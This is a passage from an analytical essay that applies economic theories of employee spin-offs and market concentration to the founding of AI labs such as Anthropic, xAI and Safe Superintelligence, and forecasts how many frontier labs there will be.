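Here v is the firm's value and A is what it would be worth with the best possible strategy. Each manager has a best guess at θ, and the firm follows an average of these guesses, weighted by each manager's influence. The gap between one manager's guess and what the firm actually does is Δ. That manager expects the firm to lose Δ² by not following the guess, and leaves to start a new firm once

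Δ² ≥ k

where k is the cost of organising one.

A manager's influence matters as much as the difference of opinion. Suppose one manager disagrees with all the others, who share the same view. If the dissenter has half the influence, the firm's strategy lies halfway between the two views, and Δ² is a quarter of the squared difference between them. If the dissenter's influence falls to 20%, Δ² rises to 64% of the squared difference, which makes leaving more than two and a half times as attractive even though nobody has changed their mind.

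This is why the model predicts more spin-offs after an acquisition or a change of chief executive. New bosses usually take influence away from existing managers, and they may also change the firm's goals, which creates new disagreements. The model also predicts that the risk of a spin-off will rise and then fall as a firm ages, because managers need time to form different views but eventually learn what works. Better firms should produce more and better spin-offs, and spin-offs should do better than other new firms.

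Klepper and Thompson had trouble explaining why the managers disagree at all. Rational people who share their evidence honestly, and know how good everyone's evidence is, should end up with the same opinion. Klepper and Thompson therefore assume that one manager is better informed than the others, who don't realise it. In an earlier version, *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (2005), they instead assumed that managers are slightly irrational about other people's opinions. The choice affects how one sees the founders, because in the later version the person who leaves has better information than the colleagues who stay. The success of spin-offs is thus, as the economists admit, virtually built into that model.

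They also assume that managers report their beliefs truthfully. Several OpenAI executives thought Altman did not. If Amodei could not believe what Altman told him, talking could not bring their views together, and even a modest disagreement could last for years. Vision and trust, the two things Amodei mentioned in June 2026, are therefore hard to separate as causes.

Klepper and Thompson's model has no term for disliking one's colleagues. If we add a term d to measure that dislike, the condition becomes Δ² + d ≥ k, which includes the rival explanations together. Differences of principle and strategy increase Δ, and personal conflict increases d. The conditions that enable a new lab, which are capital, compute and the legal freedom to leave, reduce k. The lower k is, the less serious a dispute has to be for people to leave and start a company, and when k is low enough, they may leave without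 a dispute because they want to work on something else.

### Fairchild Semiconductor

The most famous spin-off in Silicon Valley came out of a laboratory that William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, opened in Mountain View in 1955. Shockley had no real experience of running a company, and nobody who had worked with him at Bell Laboratories joined him, as his employee Gordon Moore recalled in Engineering & Science (1994). *Fairchild Semiconductor* (Laws, 2017) describes his management as paranoid and abrasive. Eight of his best researchers, including Moore, asked the laboratory's backer, Arnold Beckman, to appoint someone else to run it, but he did not.

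Shockley and the eight also disagreed about strategy. Klepper (2007), in *Silicon Valley*, writes that Shockley had abandoned silicon transistors for a device he had invented, which proved difficult to manufacture. The eight wanted to make silicon transistors. After Beckman turned them down, they had almost no influence over what the laboratory did, so both Δ and d were large.

Even so, they did not think of starting a company. Moore said that his first start-up came about "completely for negative reasons". The group had ruined its relationship with Shockley, liked working together and wanted somebody to hire all eight of them. They asked an investment bank for help, and it sent a senior partner and a young colleague, Arthur Rock. According to Lidsky and Moore (2003), the bankers said the group should start its own company and offered to find the money. Moore liked the idea partly because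 they had all bought houses nearby and would not have to move.

The bankers approached about 35 companies for money, and every one refused without meeting the group, according to Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*. Then Fairchild Camera and Instrument, an East Coast company, put in $1.38 million, or roughly $16 million in today's prices. Fairchild Semiconductor opened in 1957.

The quarrel explains why the eight left Shockley, but without Rock and Sherman Fairchild they would probably have taken jobs at an established electronics company instead of founding their own. Texas Instruments had already made a silicon transistor in 1954, so that invention did not depend on them. But their company, Fairchild, soon found a much better way of manufacturing transistors and helped to invent the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip. It is less certain that they would have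 done this as employees elsewhere.

Fairchild then lost people much as Shockley had. Klepper counts 24 companies whose main founder came directly from Fairchild, and Laws cites a family tree with 125 spin-offs by 1986. Fairchild's parent company in the East gave the chip business too little money for new factories and gave its managers very few shares. Charles Sporck, the head of production, left for National Semiconductor in 1967. Moore and Robert Noyce left the next year to found Intel, partly because Fairchild led the research on a denser kind of chip but could not get it into production. Jerry Sanders, the head of marketing, founded AMD after clashing with the new chief executive Fairchild had then hired from Motorola.

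### Cars, lasers and chips

Klepper and his colleagues traced the founders of hundreds of other companies. Of the 725 firms that entered the American car industry between 1895 and 1966, 145 (20%) were spin-offs. *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* (Klepper 2009) puts the share at 48% around Detroit and 15% elsewhere. Klepper and Thompson count 69 spin-offs among 465 laser firms, or 15%, although their paper gives 17%.

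The most successful spin-offs usually followed a dispute, as eight of the nine leading ones in the car industry did. In 1906, for example, the chief engineer and the sales manager of Olds Motor Works left after the owners withdrew support for their new four-cylinder car at the last minute. In five of eight representative laser companies, the founders wanted to develop something their employer had worked on and then dropped. One group left Spectra-Physics because the company would not make a smaller version of its laser. They founded Uniphase, which turned the idea into hand-held scanners.

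Klepper and Thompson also list the causes of 13 leading chip spin-offs in Silicon Valley. Five involved disagreements over technology and eight involved conflicts over management, with Fairchild counted in both groups. They attribute only one, Zilog, to "personal tensions". The small role this leaves for personal quarrels depends a good deal on how they label the causes. They class the revolt against Shockley as a strategic disagreement and a management conflict, while a journalist would probably have called it a revolt against an impossible boss. Under their scheme, Amodei's fights with Brockman and Musk's with Altman would also count as management conflicts.

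The evidence that acquisitions lead to spin-offs is weaker than the theory suggests. Car companies bought by another car company produced 0.078 spin-offs a year around the time of the sale, compared with 0.028 for other firms and other years. But some firms produce more spin-offs than others at all times. Among acquired firms that had spin-offs, Klepper found a rate of 0.219 around the sale and 0.130 in earlier years, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result is clearer when the buyer came from outside the industry, with 0.152 spin-offs a year around the purchase and 0.070 otherwise. Too few chip companies were acquired for Klepper to run the same test, though an earlier study of Silicon Valley found more spin-offs after outsiders bought a company or took over as chief executive.

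Klepper and Thompson designed their theory to fit these patterns, so the patterns are not an independent test of it. A simpler theory is that people leave to exploit what they have learned. *Entry by Spinoffs* (Klepper and Sleeper, 2005) found that laser spin-offs inherited knowledge that shaped what they made. Klepper and Thompson object that learning alone cannot explain why the founders were so frustrated, or why people should leave when their company is bought by an outsider, who has little to teach about the industry. Both theories seem right about Anthropic. Amodei's group left OpenAI after a dispute, and then built language models and a chatbot much like OpenAI's, using methods they had developed there.

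Spin-offs can also preserve an older approach. Thompson and Chen point out in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology* that many founders left to continue work their employer was abandoning. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence fits this description, since it returns to the kind of reinforcement learning that made DeepMind famous. So does Safe Superintelligence, which does research without selling products, as OpenAI did at first.

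### The AI cases compared

The table includes one attempt that failed and several labs that began without a known quarrel.

| Case | Trigger | Subject of dispute | Money and compute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 | Google's lead in AI after it bought DeepMind | Who should control AGI | Donations from Musk and others; later Microsoft's money and computers | Frontier lab |
| DeepMind's attempt to leave Google, 2015–2021 | The creation of Alphabet | Who should control AGI | $1 billion pledged of the $5 billion needed; Google owned the computers | No new lab |
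| Anthropic, 2021 | Loss of trust in Altman | Power, credit and safety | $124 million from investors worried about AI; later Google's and Amazon's money and chips | Frontier lab |
| xAI, 2023 | ChatGPT's success, five years after Musk left OpenAI | Control of OpenAI, then its politics and profits | About $12 billion raised in 2024; its own data centre | Close to the frontier; now part of SpaceX |
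| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | The failed removal of Altman | Altman's honesty; later, research direction | At least $3 billion; Google's chips, then Nvidia's | Independent, with no product |
| Thinking Machines, 2025 | None clear; Murati left ten months after the firing | Altman's honesty | About $2 billion at first; Nvidia's chips | Own model, below the frontier |
| AMI Labs, 2026 | Meta's reorganisation under Wang | Whether language models can reach human-level intelligence; rank | About $1 billion | Not at the frontier |
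| Ineffable and Discovery Loop, 2025–2026 | No known quarrel | None known; both founders had new research plans | More than $1 billion each; Google's computers | Too early to tell |
| DeepSeek, 2023 | Liang's own plan | None known | His hedge fund's profits and about 10,000 chips | Leading Chinese lab |
| Moonshot, 2023 | ChatGPT's success | None known at the start; later, investors' shares | More than $1 billion in a round led by Alibaba | Leading Chinese lab |

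AMI Labs fits the theory best. LeCun had disagreed with Meta's bet on language models for years without leaving. Then Zuckerberg put a much younger outsider above him, LeCun lost influence, and he left within months. Lin Junyang similarly left Alibaba's Qwen team after a reorganisation he opposed, then started a new company. Several xAI co-founders also left after SpaceX bought the company, but none of them is known to have started a competing lab.

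The theory fits the ages of the parent companies less well. Car and laser companies produced spin-offs at the highest rate when they were about 14 years old, and chip companies when they were older. OpenAI was five when Amodei's group founded Anthropic, and eight when Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. Google DeepMind's main losses of staff to new companies fit better, since they began about 14 years after DeepMind's founding.

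Without the quarrel, Amodei probably would not have left in 2020. He offered to stay if he could report to the board and avoid working with Brockman, and both conditions concerned the people he would work with or report to. Musk would presumably have stayed at OpenAI if the others had let him run it. Sutskever had stayed for at least a year while wanting Altman gone, so he might have stayed longer if the board had not fired Altman. Murati and LeCun might well have left anyway. Silver and Dean appear to have left on good terms with their employer.

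The quarrels were about strategy to varying degrees. LeCun's was largely about strategy. Musk and the other OpenAI founders agreed that they needed a company and billions of dollars, but fought over who would control it. That was a dispute about power, but also about strategy if one expects the company to build AGI, because whoever controls it will make all the later choices. Amodei's disputes were mostly about power and credit, with some disagreements of principle. Sutskever complained about Altman's honesty. He did not accuse Altman of choosing the wrong research programme, though he later said he had a new one of his own.

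**Would a similar lab have appeared anyway?** Without Anthropic, money for a similar lab would probably still have been available, but a comparable team would have been hard to assemble. Google and Amazon both wanted a share in an independent lab by 2023 and would have looked for another. Yet several start-ups of the time had plenty of money and still failed to keep up. Inflection raised about $1.5 billion, more than Anthropic had raised by the end of 2022, and Microsoft hired nearly all its staff. Anthropic started with a team that had already built the world's best language model together.

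The dispute at OpenAI gave Anthropic a team that had already worked together. High salaries and easy funding usually draw researchers away one at a time, to different employers, while a shared grievance can make a dozen people leave at once. This may be the conflict's most important contribution to Anthropic, and access to capital does not explain it. The eight researchers who left Shockley to found Fairchild also moved as a group, but nearly all of them had left Fairchild by the end of 1968, so leaving together does not guarantee that a group will last.

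xAI is harder to judge. Musk had said in 2018 that he would pursue AGI at Tesla, and ChatGPT would have given a man with his money good reason to compete even if he had liked Altman. Jeff Bezos, who has no comparable feud with an AI lab, became co-chief executive of an AI start-up for manufacturing in 2025, Axios reports. But if Musk had won control of OpenAI in 2017, he would have had no reason to build a second lab.

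Without OpenAI, somebody else would surely have challenged Google eventually, and Facebook already had a lab in 2015. A challenger set up as a nonprofit that promised to work for the world was much less likely. Altman proposed a nonprofit because he did not trust Google with AGI, and he had no known personal quarrel with its leaders at the time.

### Quarrels without labs and labs without quarrels

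A list of labs and the disputes behind them overstates the effect of conflict because it leaves out the disputes that didn't lead to a new lab. Klepper and Thompson's case studies have the same weakness, since they find quarrels behind successful spin-offs, but nobody counted the quarrels at companies that had no spin-offs. Even the leading chip companies produced only about one spin-off every ten years on average, and their managers must have quarreled more often than that.

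OpenAI has produced four spin-offs in eleven years (Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Periodic Labs), not counting xAI or smaller companies. That is more than three times the average rate for leading chip firms, but less than half of Fairchild's. OpenAI's above-average rate could reflect worse quarrels, better researchers or more generous investors.

DeepMind's founders had a serious dispute with Google but did not start a new lab. For them, k was very large because they wanted to take the whole laboratory and its budget with them. Most unhappy researchers take the easier option of joining a competitor, as did most of the people who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026.

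People also start companies while on good terms with their old colleagues. Angela Jiang, an early OpenAI product manager, started Worktrace AI, which automates business operations, and Axios lists OpenAI's strategy chief and the head of ChatGPT among its investors. There is precedent for such support in biotech, where parent companies helped finance 40% of the start-ups in a San Diego study that Klepper and Thompson cite.

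Conflict also kept apart some labs that might have merged. In 2018 Musk wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, and the other founders refused, partly because they had just spent months resisting his control. If the founders had trusted each other more, OpenAI might have become part of Tesla. The 2023 talks about merging OpenAI with Anthropic are a weaker example, because the old enmity between Altman and Amodei was only one of several obstacles.

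Conflict can also weaken labs. Three co-founders of H, a Paris company that former DeepMind researchers helped start, left four months after its launch over what Kanetkar reports as "operational differences". Thinking Machines lost four co-founders within a year. Any estimate of how many labs conflict has added should subtract the ones it has damaged.

### Non-compete clauses

Since 1872, California has refused, with few exceptions, to enforce non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining or starting a competitor for some time after they leave. Since 2024, it has also treated them as void when the employee signed them in another state. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, so Amodei, Sutskever and Murati could start competitors as soon as they left. In the model, the ban reduces k.

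Even under the ban, a company can sue former employees for stealing trade secrets, and Klepper and Thompson note that Intel, Fairchild's most famous spin-off, went to great lengths to harass people who left it to start companies. California also makes an exception for people who sell a business, since a buyer would otherwise risk paying for a company and then having to compete with its founders. A non-compete clause might therefore have bound DeepMind's founders even if they had worked in California. They worked in London, where courts will enforce such a clause if its length and scope are reasonable.

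The best evidence that non-compete laws matter comes from biotech. Klepper and Thompson describe a study by Toby Stuart and Olav Sorenson, who found that more biotech companies started up near ones that had just been bought or gone public. The effect appeared only in states that restricted non-compete clauses. They did not trace the founders and presumed that the new companies were spin-offs. If they were right, a shock such as an acquisition makes people want to leave, and whether they can start a competitor depends on the law.

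California's ban on non-compete clauses cannot explain when any AI lab was founded, because it is about 140 years older than the first of them. A country can also have many labs without such a ban. China enforces non-compete clauses but has at least five leading labs, and several of their founders had no large AI employer that could have stopped them from starting one.

The ban on non-compete clauses let Murati's group leave OpenAI, and it later let OpenAI hire several of them back. A state that enforced these clauses would probably have fewer new labs, but those labs would find it easier to keep their founders.

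### Timing, identity and number

Conflict explains the timing of some labs very well. Anthropic would almost certainly not have started in early 2021 without the fights at OpenAI the previous year. OpenAI had just released the world's best language model, and there was little outside pressure to leave. The failed attempt to remove Altman largely explains why Sutskever left in 2024. But xAI started much sooner after ChatGPT's release than after Musk's exit from OpenAI, and the new labs of 2026 started mostly because funding was available.

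Personal conflicts explain even more about who runs the labs and how they are organised than about how many there are. Anthropic's seven founders share one controlling vote and have a trust that can choose most of the board, which makes sense for people who thought OpenAI's chief executive answered to nobody. Brockman and Sutskever's refusal to give Musk control left OpenAI with a nonprofit above the company and Altman in charge of both. Musk designed and described xAI as an answer to OpenAI. With the same capital and different friendships, there might still be several labs, but they would have different leaders and probably different rules.

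Conflict explains much less about the number of labs. Of the ten main labs, five Western and five Chinese, only Anthropic and xAI clearly grew out of a dispute among founders or top leaders. OpenAI is a third if Musk's and Altman's distrust of Google counts. Without the disputes inside OpenAI, there would probably be between three and five leading Western labs today. Four seems most likely, because Google's and Amazon's money would have had a fair chance of producing one more competitor.

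Funding is a better explanation for the number of new labs than personal conflict, because founders have needed less conflict to start a lab as funding has grown. Amodei started his after years of fighting, and Dean started his without any known fight. But funding has done more to help new labs start than to help them keep up with the leaders, whose spending on compute has grown even faster. Investors have backed many labs since 2023, but none of the new Western ones has reached the frontier.

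## What the history implies for forecasts of concentration

New AI labs keep opening, but their number is a poor guide to how concentrated the industry will become. Forecasters tend to mix up four counts that have grown at very different speeds: labs founded, labs still independent, labs at the frontier, and labs that control their own compute.

### Four ways to count labs

The table covers 23 labs that set out to build general-purpose AI. The first count includes labs that later merged or gave up. A lab is independent if no larger company controls it and its founders have not left in a hire-and-license deal. A lab is at the frontier if its models were among the best at the time. A lab controls its compute if it or its parent owns most of the chips it uses.

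| End of year | Founded so far | Still independent | At the frontier | Control their own compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2018 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2021 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2023 | 16 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 2026 (early December) | 23 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

The three labs of 2014 are DeepMind, Google Brain and Facebook's lab, and OpenAI followed in 2015. Zhipu, Anthropic, MiniMax and Character.AI bring the total to eight by 2021. The next eight are Inflection, Adept, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Qwen, 01.AI and Baichuan. Safe Superintelligence, Reflection, Thinking Machines, AMI Labs, Ineffable, Discovery Loop and Pragmatik have started since. Including Cohere in Canada, Mistral in France and many smaller companies would raise the figures in the first two columns, so those figures are minimums. DeepSeek is a borderline case because its parent is its founder's hedge fund, but it appears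 in the table as independent.

The frontier column involves the most judgement. Nobody had a general-purpose model in today's sense in 2014. The two labs counted for 2018 are OpenAI and Google Brain, which both released early language models that year. The five counted for 2026 are all Western. Including the five leading Chinese labs, which are some months behind, would bring the total to ten.

Since 2021 the number of labs founded has nearly tripled, while the number at the frontier has risen by two. Only two of the five frontier labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, are independent. They are also the two that rent their compute, and both own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The other three belong to Google, Meta and SpaceX, which own their data centres. xAI reached the frontier as an independent company that relied mostly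 on its own data centres, but SpaceX bought it in February 2026.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Counting companies gives one with half the market the same weight as one with 1% of it. Economists therefore use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. It runs from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly.

Suppose four labs have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares, is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the largest lab splits into two with 25% and 15%, the index falls by 750 to 2,250. If a few people leave the largest lab and their new company takes only one percentage point from it, the index falls by 78 to 2,922. In general, a split into parts with shares *a* and *b* lowers the index by 2*ab*, so the first split reduces concentration almost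 ten times as much as the second, even though both add one lab.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same concentration. The market in the example starts at 3.3 equal firms. The split raises that to 4.4, while the small spin-off raises it only to 3.4. American authorities treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration along the AI supply chain. That threshold corresponds to between five and six equal firms.

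Anthropic took a lot of business that OpenAI might otherwise have had, so its founding reduced concentration. Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing, so it has not affected concentration as measured by sales.

### The argument for natural monopoly

The best-known case for expecting very few labs is that of Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. A lab must pay to train a model before it sells anything, and then each answer costs little to produce. If training costs F, each unit of output costs c and the lab sells q units, its average cost is

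F/q + c

If two labs divide the market equally, each spreads the fixed cost of training, F, over half as many units as a single lab would. A larger lab can therefore sell at a lower price, and a single lab would avoid paying for the same training twice. An industry is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply the whole market at a lower cost than several firms could.

Vipra and Korinek thought other forces would also favor concentration. One model can do many jobs, early leaders get scarce chips and researchers first, and users supply data that improves the product. They expected one or a few labs to lead, with intense competition among the less capable models behind them. They thought newcomers could still enter, and wrote that the compute costs of models at the level then available were too low to deter them for long.

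*Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra's (2024) follow-up, described a very different market fourteen months later. By November 2024, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4. On a ranking based on users' votes, OpenAI's best model had only a 55% chance of beating Google's on a given request. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could still enter. They still warned about concentration, but as a future risk.

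The market had also grown, and a bigger market can pay for more training runs. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for all generative AI in 2023. According to Pejic's opinion article *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026), Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At an annual rate, the two companies' combined revenue is 36 times the 2023 estimate for the whole market.

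But F has grown too. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Annualized, that is about a 90-fold increase. Some of this spending pays for serving customers, but in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training. When labs spend more on research as the market grows, the growth doesn't make room for many more labs.

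### Revenue, usage and compute in 2026

Shares of the market depend heavily on what one measures.

| Measure | Date | HHI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of models through OpenRouter | July 2026 | About 1,150 | Leaves out customers who buy directly from a lab |
| Model vendors' market shares | Early 2026 | 2,086 | Unclear where the shares come from |
| Business spending on access to models | 2026 | At least 3,025 | An Anthropic investor's estimate |
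| Compute used by the five largest Western labs | December 2025 | About 2,220 | Leaves out everyone else; wide margins of error |
| Cloud infrastructure | 2025 | 1,410 | Covers much besides AI |
| AI chips | 2025 | At least 7,400 | Based on one company's share |

OpenRouter is a service that lets developers switch easily among models. Akimitsu finds that no provider had a fifth of its traffic in July, and that Chinese models handled about two-thirds. But OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch, and large companies usually have contracts with a lab, so these provider shares probably understate concentration by a lot. Even on OpenRouter, a few commercial providers dominate some uses, including programming, translation and legal work, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

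The index value of 2,086 comes from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of model prices. Du puts the index at 4,558 in early 2023 and reports that OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% over the next three years. Du calls the market "moderately concentrated" based on the old American threshold of 2,500 for high concentration, but the market is still highly concentrated under the current threshold.

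Menlo Ventures, which owns shares in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic has 55% of spending among businesses that pay for direct access to models, nearly twice its closest rival's share. Pejic points out that the estimate misses much of what Google sells as part of its office software and cloud services. If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic's share alone contributes about 3,025 to the index.

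The compute figure is based on Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025, measured in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. OpenAI used about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. Their shares of the total are 28%, 26%, 19%, 16% and 10%, which gives an index close to that of five equal labs. If DeepMind had 2.5 million, the top of its range, the index would be about 2,450. But the five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and measured against a world total of 16 million, they contribute only about 325 points to the index. Compute can therefore look highly concentrated or hardly concentrated at all, depending on whether shares are calculated from the five labs' total or the world's.

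Vipra and Korinek were right about competition behind the frontier. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that the share of open-model downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half, with concentration falling especially fast in early 2024. They were less right about the advantage of moving first. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the AI assistant market fell below half in June 2026, a figure that Ubergizmo's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Loses Majority AI Assistant Market Share* (2026) attributes to the data company Sensor Tower. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded five years earlier, also overtook OpenAI in revenue, which should not happen if OpenAI is a natural monopolist.

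The argument may still hold for whoever leads next. Anthropic and OpenAI are increasing their compute faster than the rest of the world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that together they had 15–20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. Epoch presents this as an illustration, and the trend can't continue much longer than that because the labs' share can't exceed 100%.

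### Industries that lost most of their firms

Many industries have looked crowded shortly before most of their firms disappeared. The United States had about 270 car makers in 1909 and nine in 1941, although sales had grown enormously. Klepper, the economist who studied spin-offs, offered an explanation in 1996. A discovery that saves a dollar per car is worth ten times as much to a company that makes ten times as many cars, so large firms do more research and their costs fall faster. Prices fall too, until small newcomers can no longer survive. New firms then stop entering, and the weaker ones leave. Early entrants and spin-offs from leading firms tended to last longest.

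AI meets the main condition for concentration, since a better training method is worth more to a lab with more customers. Prices have also fallen 600-fold, by Du's calculation, between GPT-3 in 2020 and a better Google model in 2025. He finds no such steady decline for the most expensive models, so price pressure is greatest on labs behind the frontier. Five of the 16 labs founded by 2023 have already stopped competing at the frontier. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI lost their founders, while 01.AI and Baichuan gave up training the largest models or turned to something else.

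Du cites Klepper to explain why the four largest vendors' share fell from about 95% to 81%. But the leaders' share would be expected to fall while new firms are still entering an industry, so the decline does not show whether a shake-out will follow. In Klepper's account, new firms largely stop entering as the shake-out begins, but investors were still giving new AI labs a billion dollars at a time in December 2026. Trailing AI companies can also download a competitor's model or rent the same chips, whereas a small car maker in 1910 could not use Ford's factory.

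### A forecast from entry and exit

A simple forecast of the number of frontier labs needs three numbers: how many new labs start each year, how likely a new lab is to reach the frontier, and how likely a frontier lab is to drop out in a given year. Next year's total is this year's total, plus the number of new labs times their chance of reaching the frontier, minus this year's total times the chance of dropping out.

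Eleven of the Western labs in the table started between 2021 and 2026, or about two a year. Anthropic and xAI reached the frontier, so the success rate is 2 in 11, or 18%. For exits, there were three Western frontier labs at the start of each year from 2022 to 2024 and about four at the start of 2025 and 2026, which adds up to 17 lab-years. One lab disappeared in that time, when Google merged Brain into DeepMind, so the exit rate is about 6% a year. Starting from five labs, the sum for 2027 is

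5 + (2 × 0.18) − (5 × 0.06) = 5.06

Repeating this for five years gives 5.3 labs at the end of 2031. Other reasonable readings of the same cases give quite different answers.

| Assumption | Chance of reaching the frontier | Yearly exit rate | Frontier labs at the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 entrants count | 18% | 6% | 5.3 |
| Only the five entrants of 2021–2023 count, because the others have had less time | 40% | 6% | 7.2 |
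| No newcomer succeeds, and exits double | 0% | 12% | 2.6 |
| Frontier labs drop out as often as those five entrants lost their independence | 18% | 25% | 2.3 |

The 25% annual rate comes from four labs (Character.AI, Inflection, Adept and xAI) losing their independence in about 16 lab-years, counting Anthropic's. That rate is probably too high for frontier labs, since xAI remained one after SpaceX bought it.

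A single case can change the forecast substantially. If xAI had failed, the success rate would be 9% and the forecast 4.5 labs. If Inflection had also succeeded, the rate would be 27% and the forecast 6.1 labs. The usual 95% confidence interval for 2 successes in 11 runs from 2% to 52%, and for 1 exit in 17 it runs from almost 0% to 29%. Combining the lowest success rate with the highest exit rate gives one lab in 2031, and the opposite combination gives ten. Even these ranges assume that the cases are independent, but the same investors, chip shortages and enthusiasm affected all of them.

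About five Western frontier labs is still the best single guess, mainly because nothing in the record strongly suggests that the number will rise or fall. This estimate leaves out comebacks such as Meta's, which added a frontier lab without anyone founding one, and Chinese labs that may catch up. It also doesn't predict how unequal the five will be.

### Knowledge and compute

Departing researchers can take knowledge with them but not data centres, so forecasts of concentration depend heavily on which matters more. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published new evidence on this question. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the year's Claude models, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

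A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost around $200 million. An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so if training uses 40% of that speed, the run would take about 70 million chip-hours, at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Ineffable or Discovery Loop could pay for several such runs. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning. In a reply to the post, a commenter points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

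The final training run is only part of the cost, however. Epoch has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. A new lab whose founders remember which experiments worked can skip some of them, which probably helped Anthropic in 2021. But the lab must then find its own improvements, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

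Some knowledge is also of little use without a large computer. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In his invented example, a method multiplies the efficiency of a small run by 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by 4. A researcher who takes such a method to a lab that can't afford large runs gains almost nothing from it.

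### AI that does research

Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A start-up can pay for the same help with research if a lab sells access to its best model, but a leading lab that keeps its best model to itself extends its lead.

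Even equal help would leave a start-up short of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where labour includes the work of both people and AI. A lab with as much labour as the leader but a hundredth of its compute would progress at about an eighth of the leader's speed. The evaluation group METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share is below half once one allows for the extra compute that Anthropic gave its researchers. If he is right, automation makes people less of a bottleneck and chips more of one, which favours the labs that already have chips.

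This would lower the success rate of new labs in the forecast. An agreement to slow down would probably raise it. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that labs stop at common limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. If only the leading labs stopped, the others would have time to catch up.

### Public listings

Anthropic's listing gave it access to public investors, while OpenAI was still private in early December. Pejic argues that OpenAI is now stuck because its operating loss in the third quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, and new investors would therefore want a price far below its last private target of $1.25 trillion. He concedes that the two companies' accounts differ. The ratio also exaggerates the gap in strength, since Anthropic's loss was small. But if investors do prefer Anthropic, a large lead in funding could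 give it a large lead in compute.

Stock market listings may also help new labs form. Employees who can sell their shares no longer need to stay for the money, and some can fund a start-up themselves. Anthropic's thousands of shareholding employees are therefore a likely source of the next spin-offs, though probably few of these will be frontier labs.

### Shared owners and suppliers

All these counts treat the labs as separate competitors, but many share investors. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and has stakes in Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence, Ineffable and Discovery Loop. Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, and in November 2025 it and Nvidia announced $15 billion of funding for Anthropic, as Axios reported. Nvidia has also invested in Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Ineffable. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek listed Microsoft as OpenAI's only large technology investor and Alphabet as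 Anthropic's largest, but some companies now have money in both labs.

An investor with stakes in two competitors gains less when one takes customers from the other. If DeepMind and Anthropic acted as one company, the compute index for the five labs would rise by about 1,000, to roughly 3,200. This is an upper limit, because Google does not control Anthropic and the two compete hard for customers. An investor hedging against the failure of its own models may also support a lab that would otherwise have to sell itself. Cross-investment would then lower the exit rate while making the surviving labs less independent.

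The labs' suppliers overlap even more. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and Anthropic also rents from SpaceX. One company supplies about 86% of AI chips. Akimitsu adds that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging those chips need, and that ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the machines for printing the most advanced chips. A new lab doesn't make any of these markets less concentrated, so if TSMC's factories stopped, having five frontier labs instead of one would make little difference.

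### Forecasts with dates

Few forecasters have said how many leading labs there will be by a given date, so few forecasts can be checked. Vipra and Korinek's 2023 forecast was for "a single, or a small number." Only the weaker prediction, a small number, came true, and almost any plausible outcome would have satisfied it.

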